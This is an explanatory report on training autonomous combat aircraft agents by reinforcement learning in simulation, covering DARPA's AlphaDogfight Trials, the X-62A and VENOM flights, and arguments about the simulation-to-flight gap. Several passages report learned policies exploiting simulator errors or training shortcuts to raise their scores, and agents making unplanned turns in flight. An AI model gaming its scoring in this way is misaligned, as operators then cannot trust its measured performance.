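# Training autonomous combat aircraft in simulation, and how far the learned behaviour carries over to real flight

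## How a combat aircraft agent is trained in simulation, and what can differ in flight

An autonomous combat aircraft is a military aircraft that software can manoeuvre, and in some designs use to fight, without a pilot touching the controls. The US Air Force has flown such software since 2022 in the X-62A VISTA, a one-off research version of the F-16 fighter. It has also flown the software in ordinary operational F-16s since July 2026, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency. Pilots sit in the cockpit on all these flights, ready to take over. The Air Force has also awarded contracts for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters.

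The agent is the software that chooses the aircraft's commands or tactics. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the traditional way to build one by hand, in which developers interview experts and turn their answers into a script of rules, such as a decision tree. This is slow, and knowledge tends to be lost between the interview and the program. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a numerical reward scores the outcome, and training adjusts a neural network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it commands.

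The rules in a hand-written script can also be wrong for a real aircraft, but an engineer can read them and find the mistake. A learned policy is a large table of numerical weights, all shaped by training in the simulator, and mistakes in it are harder to find by reading. This is why researchers study how the policy behaves outside the simulator.

Air combat within visual range is close manoeuvring, or dogfighting, and the winner is usually whoever gets behind the other aircraft. Combat beyond visual range depends on sensors and missiles. Sun and Tan (2026), whose *BVR Sim* simulates this longer-range combat, say it requires saving energy, judging whether a radar track is good enough to act on, rationing missiles, supporting a missile after launch and dodging incoming ones. Many of these choices are irreversible and their benefits come late, which makes them harder to learn by trial and error.

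### One turn of the training loop

Pope, Ide and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lockheed Martin, built an agent for a simulated dogfighting contest in 2020. Their 2021 paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, gives figures for a complete training loop.

Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives its own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health". These values are exact because the simulator does not model sensor noise. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 units converts them into aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. A flight dynamics model, the equations and data that predict how an aircraft responds to commands, then calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later, and the cycle repeats. A fight ends when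 one side's health reaches zero or after five minutes. An aircraft that drops below 1,000 feet also has its health reduced to zero.

The reward in the contest came from gunnery alone. An aircraft does damage while its opponent sits between 500 and 3,000 feet away, inside a cone of 2 degrees projecting from its nose. With *d* as the distance in feet, the damage per second is

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

so it falls from 1 at the near edge to nothing at the far edge. An untrained policy may never point the nose that precisely, and a policy that never scores has nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent and closing on it, and penalties for letting the opponent do the same or for flying too low. Engineers call this reward shaping.

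Then comes the update. The training program stores each step (observation, command, reward, next observation) in a memory of five million entries and draws batches of 256 from it. With these it adjusts two kinds of network. The critic estimates how much reward will follow a given command. Its target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of what the next situation is worth:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ V(s′)

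Here, s is the situation, a the command, r the reward, V(s′) the estimated value of the next situation, and γ the discount, set at 0.99 per step. Training then shifts the policy network towards commands to which the critic gives high values, with a bonus for varied choices so that the network keeps exploring.

With this discount and fifty steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent of an immediate one, so the next few seconds dominate what the policy learns. That suits a gunfight but would suit missile combat badly. In one of Sun and Tan's test cases, a missile fired from 16 nautical miles took 28 seconds to arrive, which is 1,400 steps at that rate. In their simulator, the policy makes a decision only every 0.4 seconds, so the same missile flight spans 70 decisions.

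Opponents change during training. Pope and colleagues started with easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more than half its fights, they added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent itself, which is called self-play. They used thirty opponents in addition to self-play. The finished agent had three policies trained this way, one for gaining position and two for shooting, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Each of the first three took up to a month to train on a machine that ran 21 copies of the simulator at once.

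### What lies between the command and the aircraft

The F-16's designers gave it relaxed static stability to make it more manoeuvrable, so the bare airframe does not settle back into balanced flight after a disturbance. Computers keep it flyable by making continual corrections, an arrangement known as fly-by-wire. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Gregory Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, repeats the saying that an F-16 pilot does not fly the jet directly but sends it a "request".

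The inner-loop controller is the software that takes a desired motion, such as a roll rate, and moves the control surfaces until the aircraft achieves it. *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (2021) describes the same arrangement in an F-16 simulator, where an autopilot sets the targets and a low-level controller tracks them and keeps the aircraft stable. An agent takes the place of the pilot or the autopilot. The four commands from Pope and colleagues' agent went to the inputs of the flight control system, and the agents in DARPA's first X-62A flights likewise controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. Sun and Tan's policy works one level higher. It commands a change of heading (at most 45 degrees), altitude (80 metres) or speed (80 metres per second) and decides whether to fire, and a conventional controller tuned to each aircraft type carries out the change.

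Below the controller, in the simulator, is the flight dynamics model. The usual kind has six degrees of freedom: the aircraft can move along three axes and rotate about three. At each time step the program looks up, in tables of aerodynamic data, the forces and turning moments for the current speed, airflow angles and control-surface positions. Newton's laws give the rest:

m(V̇ + ω × V) = F

Jω̇ + ω × Jω = M

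Force F determines how quickly the velocity V of an aircraft of mass m changes, and moment M determines how quickly its rotation rate ω changes, given its resistance to turning J. The cross products appear because the axes turn with the aircraft. Search's F-16 model has thirteen equations, three each for forces, moments, attitude and position, and one for the lag between throttle movement and thrust. The program adds up the changes over very short time steps, measured in hundredths of a second in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

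The laws of motion in such a model are well established, so its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the real aircraft, depends on the tables and on what the modellers left out. For example, many models treat the Earth as flat, which hardly matters in a dogfight, and the airframe as perfectly rigid, which might matter.

### The simulation-to-flight gap

Suppose a policy wins 90 per cent of its fights in the simulator and 70 per cent of the same fights in the air. The difference of 20 points is its simulation-to-flight gap. In general, for a policy π,

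G(π) = S(π) − F(π)

where S is the expected score in simulation and F the expected score in flight, with the policy and the scoring rule the same in both. "Expected" means the average over many runs. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) defines the gap in this signed form, so that a positive number means the policy does worse in reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, take the absolute value instead, which hides the direction.

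In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish differences between the simulated and real worlds from differences in how a given policy scores in them. If a simulator is wrong only about something the policy never relies on, the score holds. But training can exploit even a slight error, and they warn that a policy may do very well in simulation merely by doing so, with gains that disappear in real flight.

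A score measures only what its designers thought to count, however, so behaviour can change without affecting the score. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an example from flights of a small uncrewed interceptor. Each training run ended when the aircraft reached its target, so the training score did not cover what happened next. In flight, the aircraft continued through the virtual target's position, and in three of six engagements the policy then turned it aggressively to get the target back in view. On a crewed fighter, a violent, unplanned turn near another aircraft would matter much more than the score.

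Mismatches can enter the loop at four points, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025): in what the agent observes, what its commands do, what state follows, and how the reward counts it. For a combat aircraft the main sources are these:

- Aerodynamics: the tables are inaccurate for some speeds and angles, and simple models cannot fully capture turbulence.
- Actuators: control surfaces take time to move, and in the F-16 model of *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) the horizontal tail can turn no faster than 60 degrees per second.
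- Delays: real sensors, data links and computers all add time between an event and the response to it.
- Sensors: a real radar can be ambiguous about range and speed, a warning receiver can report threats that do not exist, and an infrared tracker can lose its target against the sky.
- Opponents: a real adversary may do something that no training opponent did.
- Weapons models: the simulated gun in *Coordinated Strategies* reaches 3.5 kilometres across 8 degrees, nearly four times as far as the one Pope and colleagues used, and a policy learns its distances from whichever gun it had.
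- Rules of flight: airspace limits, safe separation and automatic safety systems may be absent from training, and the reward for Pope and colleagues' two shooting policies had a penalty for flying too low but none for passing too close.

When a flight goes badly, it can be hard to tell which of these caused it. The interceptor's developers first flew it against a real moving aircraft, which was hard to keep in the camera's view, and they could not tell whether a miss came from the policy or from the perception software. They then gave the policy a virtual target, so that the test no longer depended on the camera, and the interceptions worked.

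### From simulator to aircraft

Developers test a trained agent in stages before flying it. The first stage is software-in-the-loop testing, in which the flight version of the software runs against a simulated aircraft on ordinary computers. The next is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the aircraft is still simulated but the software runs on the real flight computers. Some tests also link several simulators that exchange data and keep a common time, which is called co-simulation. Ground tests on the aircraft follow, and then flight. Search writes that this process took months of planning across dozens of organisations for DARPA's first dogfighting agents.

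The hardware stage can expose problems before a real aircraft is involved. When Pope and colleagues moved their trained agent to a different type of graphics processor, its simulated fights changed. Identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding, though the team did not confirm the cause. The difference compounded fifty times a second and was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. They fixed the problem by cutting off the surplus decimals in training.

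The VENOM programme moved from simulation to flight with operational F-16s, fitted with a kit that lets a pilot hand control to an agent. Simulated combat testing began in 2024 with one against one, then two against two, at both short and long range, according to *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* by AFLCMC, the Air Force centre that manages such projects. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that flights in June 2026 tested the modified jet itself, and that an agent took control in the air a month later. The programme manager, James Valpiani, told Aerospace America that the agents would begin with dogfights and move to longer ranges, then to two against two and four against four, much as a new pilot does.

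On the X-62A, developers can also fly an agent, revise it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A separate safety system makes this possible. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current.

Both companies and laboratories develop the agents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as suppliers of agents for the first X-62A dogfights, while AFRL had its own programme for combat beyond visual range. DARPA has declined to name the companies behind the agents now flying in VENOM aircraft. The Air Force buys the autonomy software for collaborative combat aircraft separately from the airframe, according to its announcement *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA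 contracts*, so the company that trains an agent may not be the one that knows the aircraft best. Researchers in China also work on these agents, including Tan at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an.

Views differ on how much to rely on simulation. DARPA and AFRL train in simulation first, then use flights to find and correct differences between simulation and reality. A more cautious approach is to use simulation but keep the learned part of the system small, leave the rest to conventional control, and rely on data from real flights. Search takes a similar view, recommending the simplest reliable method for each task and hoping to make more recorded data from crewed F-16s available. In Search's trials, a simple conventional controller flew a simulated F-16 through a virtual tunnel without trouble, but reinforcement learning did not do so reliably. That attempt took only a week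 and involved little tuning, however, and Search still rates reinforcement learning highly for air-to-air combat.

The third position is that armed forces should not field agents trained this way at all, because success in a simulator does not show how an agent will behave in situations the simulator leaves out. Someone who holds this position could still support research flights with a safety pilot aboard, since the objection is to using such agents in combat.

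## The case for training in simulation before flight

Supporters of simulation want agents to be tested in real flight before they are used in combat. In AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Chris Ristich, a director at AFRL, lists the parts of this process: a digital test environment, the X-62A "to rapidly explore new autonomy/AI behaviors", and uncrewed flights for final validation. DARPA planned a similar process for its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which led to the first X-62A dogfights, with agents moving from the simulator to small uncrewed aircraft and then to the F-16. Before any of these flights, DARPA held a contest entirely in simulation.

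### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA launched the AlphaDogfight Trials in September 2019 to reduce the risk of the larger ACE programme. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran them. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers wanted to find out whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight, whether companies from outside the defence industry would take part, and whether a contest would speed up the work. Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force colonel in charge of ACE, also wanted "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

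DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. There was no prize money. One of the firms had four people, and Heron had about thirty.

APL gave every team the same simulator, which was built around JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics program, and ran much faster than real time. APL also supplied opponents to practise against. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A harder one recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response, such as braking sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The best came from self-play, in which each new agent trained against its predecessors and faced the stronger ones more often.

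At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled simply to fly the aircraft, Aviation Week reported in *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, said that a week before the trial Heron's agents were "not very good at flying". By the second trial in January 2020, four months after work began, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves pilots learn for close combat, according to Javorsek.

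The pandemic delayed the finals and moved them online, and DARPA used the extra time to add a practice round in May. On the last day, 20 August 2020, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final.

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset in a replica cockpit. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Falco won 5–0. Banger changed tactics between fights and lasted longer each time, but never hit Falco. The score is less impressive because Falco had exact information about both aircraft and relied on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training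 rules forbid.

Bell attributed Falco's success to the variety of its training. Over about five weeks, it fought a league of 102 agents with different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and network designs. Host reports another explanation, from Heron's vice president of research, Brett Darcey, in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Darcey said Heron used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, while some rivals used expert systems (rules written by hand) or hybrids. Either explanation could be right, but the teams differed in too many ways for the contest to separate the causes.

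### Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent

Pope and colleagues describe how the agent that lost the final, whose training loop appears in the previous section, divided the work among three specialist policies. One tried to reach the "control zone", a region behind the opponent where a pursuer cannot be shaken off. An aggressive shooter favoured close shots, which do the most damage, even if they left it exposed. A conservative shooter valued shots from any distance equally and worked harder to avoid being hit. The team froze these three policies, then spent up to a week training the selector that switches between them.

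The team built much of the pilots' knowledge into the rewards. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the engineers adjusted the reward formulas until the behaviour looked right. The team also started every practice fight for the two shooters with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone, so the shooters spent little time on the long approach and a lot of time shooting and being shot at.

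Pope and colleagues built thirteen versions of the complete agent and tested each in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The first version won 52 more fights than it lost, and the version they entered in the finals won 134 more than it lost. At the contest's limit of five minutes a fight, flying those 3,900 test fights with two real aircraft would take up to 325 hours in the air, not counting any training.

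This agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Against Falco, it scored 7 per cent more gun hits but from further away, where each did less damage, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet while Falco kept closing in. The team suspected that this behaviour came from a shortcut in training. It had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters more practice, and had never shown the agent how much health the opponent had left. The agent probably learned to set up for the next pass even when one more second of shooting would have won the fight.

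Both sides of the wider argument can use this episode. A small convenience in training changed the agent's behaviour in the contest, even though the flight model was the same. But the team lost only a computer match in finding the fault, and supporters of simulation would rather find faults there than in flight.

### The flying that Heron's training would have taken

Reports of the contest all put Heron's training at about 4 billion runs or examples, but they differ on what was counted and how much experience it represents. *AI Versus Ace*, a short news item from 2020, reports 4 billion dogfights and equates them with roughly 12 years of experience. DIGIT reports "over 4 billion simulations". Aviation Week gives Heron's own figure of at least 4 billion "training examples", but puts the experience at 30 years.

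The likeliest meaning is 4 billion steps of the training loop. This is an inference from Falco's control rate, which Bell gave as about ten commands a second in a question session that Aviation Today (2020) reported:

4,000,000,000 steps ÷ 10 steps per second = 400,000,000 seconds ≈ 111,000 hours ≈ 12.7 years

That closely matches the 12-year figure. The alternatives fit less well, as the table shows. Its last column gives how much faster than real time Heron's combined computers would have had to run to finish in five weeks.

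| If "4 billion" counts | Simulated flying | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, at 10 a second | 12.7 years | about 130 times real time |
| Steps, at 50 a second | 2.5 years | about 26 times real time |
| Dogfights of only ten seconds each | about 1,270 years | about 13,000 times real time |

A few computers running many copies of a fast simulator could plausibly reach 130 times real time, but 13,000 times would be a much larger undertaking for a firm of thirty people. Aviation Week's figure of 30 years would require about 9.5 billion steps at Falco's rate, which is consistent with the words "at least".

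The DoD Comptroller's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* lists $14,818 as the hourly rate that one part of the department charges another for flying an Air Force F-16C. At that rate, 111,000 hours would cost about $1.6 billion. At the time of the contest, the rate was $9,054, according to the *FY 2020 Reimbursable Rates*, and the same hours would have cost about $1 billion. Both totals would double because a dogfight needs two aircraft. The 2026 rate covers only operation and maintenance, not the crew's pay or the price of the jet.

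Flying time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A hundred F-16s would have to fly three hours every day for a year to supply that experience once. The total is about 55 times Banger's 2,000 hours.

However, Heron may not have needed 4 billion steps. Simulated steps cost little, so Heron had little reason to use fewer. Engineers who had to train in real aircraft would choose methods that learn from less data or start from recordings of human pilots. If such methods needed only a hundredth as much flying, one training run would take 1,100 hours and cost about $16 million for one aircraft, and testing a second reward formula would require another run. Simulation still looks far cheaper on that assumption, though the saving is much less than $1.65 billion.

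Practice in simulation is cheap, but a programme that relies on it can still be expensive. Search puts the investment behind ACE at tens of millions of dollars, along with years of specialised software and hardware and the work of hundreds of experts.

### Crashes, opponents and secrecy

An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and in an aircraft some of them are fatal. Bell told Aviation Week that in the earlier trials, Heron's agents broke the contest's altitude floor of 1,000 feet above the ground in almost half of defensive situations. Not every breach would have been a crash, but the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that early agents repeatedly flew into the ground, and that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, after a year of practice. Falco itself sometimes passed within 100 feet of its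 opponents. A safety pilot could prevent most of these accidents in a real aircraft, but would have to make thousands of last-moment recoveries at high speed and would eventually make one too late.

Simulation also supplies opponents that an air force does not have. A squadron can practise only against the aircraft and pilots available that day. In simulation, Pope and colleagues used thirty opponents and Heron used more than a hundred. The simulated aircraft are just as easy to change. Trevithick (2020) reports in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* that the first trial used F-15s and the second, two months later, used F-16s. After the contest, Lockheed Martin planned to add models of small drones and the F-22, give the agent incomplete information, and use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy does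 not depend on one exact model.

Simulation also allows training on equipment failures that would be too dangerous for a test pilot to repeat in flight. A programmer can stop an engine or disable a sensor at low altitude ten thousand times, with small variations.

Some developers value simulation because an agent may discover things there that nobody taught it. Eric Squires, who helped lead the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) team, said this was a surprise and a major lesson of the contest (GTRI, 2020). His team finished sixth, so it had less reason than most to promote the event. Squires called the simulator a very good place to test ideas, but said a gap remained between it and live flight.

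Simulation also helps keep tactics secret, though this benefit is harder to document. When real aircraft fly, other people can watch them, photograph them and record their radar signals. A simulated fight can take place in a locked room, so an air force can try out a new tactic, or its best estimate of an enemy missile, without revealing either. Simulation can also open the work to more developers. DARPA could bring in small firms from outside the usual defence contractors because the contest used an unclassified, open-source model of the F-16. However, the most accurate models tend to be restricted. Search notes that large defence companies own powerful, high-fidelity simulators that most researchers cannot use.

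### Speed of revision

When a team finds a fault in a simulated agent, it can change the reward or the opponents and restart training the same day. For example, Heron's agents often breached the altitude floor in the earlier trials, so Heron made eliminating these breaches its main goal for the finals. In the fifth fight, Banger deliberately took the combat down to the floor, and Falco stayed above it.

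Search reports that in 2022 the AI Accelerator run jointly by the Department of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed a team to take part in ACE. The team trained a Liquid Time-constant Network, a kind of neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input, and had it flying live within six months. Other ACE teams could take years, according to Search.

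Reaching real flight in six months is impressive, but an agent can get there quickly and still fly worse than it did in the simulator. The team also joined a programme that already had a simulator, a test process and an aircraft that could carry new software, so a newcomer without these would probably take longer. Even with them, Search reports that the long preparation for flight often forced ACE teams to give up exploring other algorithms.

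Companies use speed as a selling point. Janes reported that when Shield AI bought Heron in July 2021, it said the two together would "accelerate the deployment of advanced AI pilots" to existing and future aircraft. Shield AI sells such software, so it had an obvious interest in saying this. DARPA officials disagreed about how close deployment was. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, said at the finals that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek said the same week that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16. Six years later, in the VENOM tests, agents took control of operational F-16s, but for research and with pilots aboard.

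### What the case must show to succeed

Training in simulation can save money even when the gap between simulation and flight is large. A thousand hours of flying to find and correct the simulator's errors would cost about $15 million at the 2026 rate, less than one per cent of the cost of doing all of Heron's training in flight. Supporters therefore have to show that an affordable number of flights will find the errors that matter and that retraining will remove them without creating new ones, but not that the simulator is accurate in every respect.

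Rare faults are hard to find. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 flight hours has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 1,000 hours of testing. More simulation will not reveal it if it comes from something the simulator leaves out.

Training in simulation should also be compared with the realistic alternatives, which are to write the tactics by hand or to learn only a small part of the task and leave the rest to conventional control. The saving over 111,000 hours of real flight is weak evidence for simulation, because no air force would have flown that many hours to train one agent. Falco beat rivals that included hand-written and hybrid systems, which is some evidence for learning, but it did so in a simulator. Supporters need to show that a learned agent keeps its advantage over those alternatives in the same real aircraft, and that the advantage justifies the extra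 testing.

The last difficulty is simulating the enemy, because flight tests can correct a model of the aircraft much more easily than a model of an opponent. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the trials, told Aviation Week that the agency had picked the dogfight as a "closed-world problem", the kind that algorithms master easily. Longer-range combat between teams of aircraft is much less closed. Friendly pilots can imitate an adversary in tests of such combat, but they have to guess at its tactics and weapons, as the programmers did. Supporters of simulation must show that training against many invented opponents prepares a combat agent for a real one unlike any of them.

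## The case against relying on simulation

Some critics of simulation would still train agents in a simulator first, but think the Air Force gains little by making simulators ever more realistic. Others would not arm an agent based only on its record in simulation, however good the record or the simulator.

### Simple environments before detailed ones

Search made the first objection in 2025, starting with sensors, and it calls rigid copying of their performance "a losing strategy". Two F-16s of the same model may carry different radars and warning receivers, and a software update can change a sensor's range or scan rate. Engineers could spend years accurately copying a sensor that the Air Force no longer flies by the time they finish.

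DARPA's dogfights with the X-62A avoided this problem because the agent received its opponent's position and movement directly, in perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas raw sensor data could run to megabits per second. Someone still has to decide how to convert that data into a form an agent can use, and *Search* proposes trying many options quickly.

Search also argues that detailed simulators are often detailed in the wrong places. Cockpit layout and a sense of motion help a person connect the simulator with the real aircraft, but may do nothing for a neural network. Search's alternative is Tunnel, the program behind the virtual-tunnel trials mentioned earlier. It has fewer than 300 lines of code, and its corridor is 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. Anyone with basic programming skills can change what the agent senses, what it controls and how it earns rewards.

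Search learned from even small changes. An agent given the aircraft's own state, such as its speed and attitude, as well as its distances from the walls did worse than one given the distances alone, although neither was reliable. Working alone, Search then took less than a week to turn the corridor into a small mission with terrain, missile sites, an out-of-date list of those sites and no GPS. A conventional autopilot could fly the route, but it strayed into missile range when its sensors did not detect that the list was wrong, a weakness that more accurate aerodynamics would not have exposed.

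These trials show that one person can change a simple environment quickly. They do not show that the resulting agents fly better, because Search includes no real flights of these agents and no comparable agents trained in a detailed simulator. Search proposes comparing hundreds of combinations of sensors and training methods in Tunnel, then moving the most promising ones into more detailed simulators such as JSBSim. Tunnel's simplicity could skew the first round by eliminating methods that need realistic physics to work.

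Tom Jones, who ran Northrop Grumman's aeronautics business, said in 2024 that detailed models uncover problems before flight testing, according to The War Zone's *Everything New We Just Learned About The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. A year earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had called such digital engineering "over-hyped", though he still saw major uses for it. Both were discussing aircraft design, where the physics changes slowly. Search's criticism concerns sensors and enemies, which change much faster, so all three could be right.

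Search has since become the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the autonomy software's first live flight on one of these jets. The agent only had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot could do. It turned inappropriately, and Search put the aircraft on a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. The article does not give the cause, which could have been a simple software bug, so the episode is not evidence of a bad simulator.

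The same article considers simulators important for mapping how reliably an agent performs each task. Operators would then have to judge whether the training conditions hold in combat, including whether the real sensors supply data as good as the simulated ones. Search adds that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not protect an agent from a bug in its latest update.

### Learning the tactics but not the flying

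Some engineers would have aircraft learn less in simulation. Steve Fendley of Kratos, which makes the XQ-58A Valkyrie drone, said the company had "drawn a box around deterministic approaches", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*. His reason was that fighter crews must trust completely that an uncrewed aircraft will do what they expect.

Determinism alone does not distinguish scripts from learned policies, because a trained network with fixed weights can also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. Fendley's concern seems to be whether a person can predict what the aircraft will do, which is much easier with written rules. However, a script cannot respond well to a situation its author never imagined.

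Several companies have tried to combine reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. General Atomics flew its MQ-20A Avenger drone for 30 minutes in 2022 with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. According to Aviation Week's *Advanced AI Agent Flies MQ-20A With Sensor Payload*, ordinary code set the aircraft's operating limits, and the agent worked out the best way to reach an objective within them. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told Inside Unmanned Systems that its Hivemind software starts with basic behaviours, then adds team tactics using expert systems and reinforcement learning.

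Aurora Flight Sciences entered the AlphaDogfight Trials with agents that combined machine learning, hand-written rules and conventional guidance and control. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2022) call these agents "robust, trustable and capable". Heron's fully learned agent beat Aurora's heavily, but the contest took place in the simulator that Heron's agent had trained in. It therefore could not test how well the agents would perform when the real aircraft differs from the simulated one, which is when conventional control should help most.

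The right mixture may also depend on where the aircraft is. Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* reports that Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril told a panel that nobody wants an agent to try a new altitude on the approach to an airport, where fixed procedures keep everyone safe. Van Timmeren said an agent could have more freedom far from other traffic.

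The Air Force has built a similar division into its collaborative combat aircraft. Each jet has flight autonomy, the safety-critical software that keeps it flying, and separate mission autonomy, which acts as the pilot. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, described this arrangement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Because the interface between the two is standard, a supplier can update the mission software without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

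Neither Helfrich nor Bradley (2026), whose *Beyond the Airframe* explains the same division from Shield AI's side, says how much of either part is learned. Andrew Hunter, then the U.S. Air Force's acquisition chief, said in 2024 that the first aircraft's autonomy would be useful but "more limited" than later versions, The War Zone reported. How much is learned may also depend on who wins the contract. The Air Force is running a competition in two six-month phases and expects to choose a main supplier of mission autonomy by summer 2027.

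This makes recent flights hard to interpret. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind flew several of these jets together in November using tactics for combat beyond visual range. The flights show that the software works in the air, but outsiders cannot count them as evidence for or against learning in simulation unless Shield AI discloses which behaviours it trained and which it wrote by hand.

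### Four officers who distrust the simulated record

The second objection has military as well as humanitarian supporters. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (summer 2025), Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers make the military case. The four have thousands of hours between them in drones and stealth fighters. They want to keep autonomous combat aircraft out of regular service until the aircraft have been proven in realistic combat scenarios, and to buy only enough for experiments until then.

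Critics mainly object that a simulation contains only what its developers already know. Real air combat involves radio waves, data links and sensors that may contradict each other. A pilot's display may show friends as enemies, or aircraft that do not exist. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, cannot add an enemy trick that nobody has thought of. Real combat provides few chances to correct the simulation, because the last two documented American victories over crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017.

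Learned software can perform much worse in a new setting. Browne and colleagues cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to another hospital, even though they kept every factor they had thought of the same. The drop came from details such as lighting and how staff took the images. Classifying images is different from flying a combat aircraft, but the example is relevant because the researchers had tried to prevent the problem.

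Browne and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is weaker. They cite a 2023 article on such cars by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, who argued that statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. But they write that companies like Waymo had yet to field fully autonomous vehicles successfully, when Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Waymo reached that point using both simulation and many millions of miles of driving on real roads. The example therefore supports their demand for realistic testing more than their pessimism.

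Their further claim that the most advanced algorithms only "regurgitate training data in complex ways" is too strong. According to Aerospace America, Van Timmeren said agents in DARPA's ACE programme came up with new behaviour in situations familiar to human pilots. But new behaviour can still be bad, and an agent may surprise its own side for that reason.

One could reply that human pilots also go to war after training mostly in exercises and simulators. The officers answer that instructors do not try to show a new wingman every situation, but teach the wingman to cope with the unexpected and to recognise when the tactical picture makes no sense. To test whether an agent can learn this too, an air force could surprise it in flight with tactics and sensor faults that its developers did not know about.

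### The shared-error argument

A more general argument against simulated records applies to simple and detailed simulators alike:

1. Training optimises the policy against a model of the aircraft, its sensors and its opponents.
2. Optimisation seeks out the model's errors, because exploiting them can raise the score.
3. Tests that use the same model share those errors.
4. Such tests therefore cannot reveal them.

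The first step of the argument is true of any part of the system that learns in the simulator. Engineers can make that part smaller, as Kratos and General Atomics have done, or train some of it on recordings of real flights.

The second step is true to a degree, and some arithmetic helps to show how much. In the notation used earlier, a policy's simulated score is its flight score plus the gap:

S(π) = F(π) + G(π)

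Training raises a policy's simulated score, whether the gain comes from real skill or from simulator error. Suppose a team has 1,000 policies that would each win 50 per cent of their fights in the air, and the simulator misjudges each win rate at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest simulated win rate will appear to win about 66 per cent of its fights, with the extra 16 points due entirely to simulator error.

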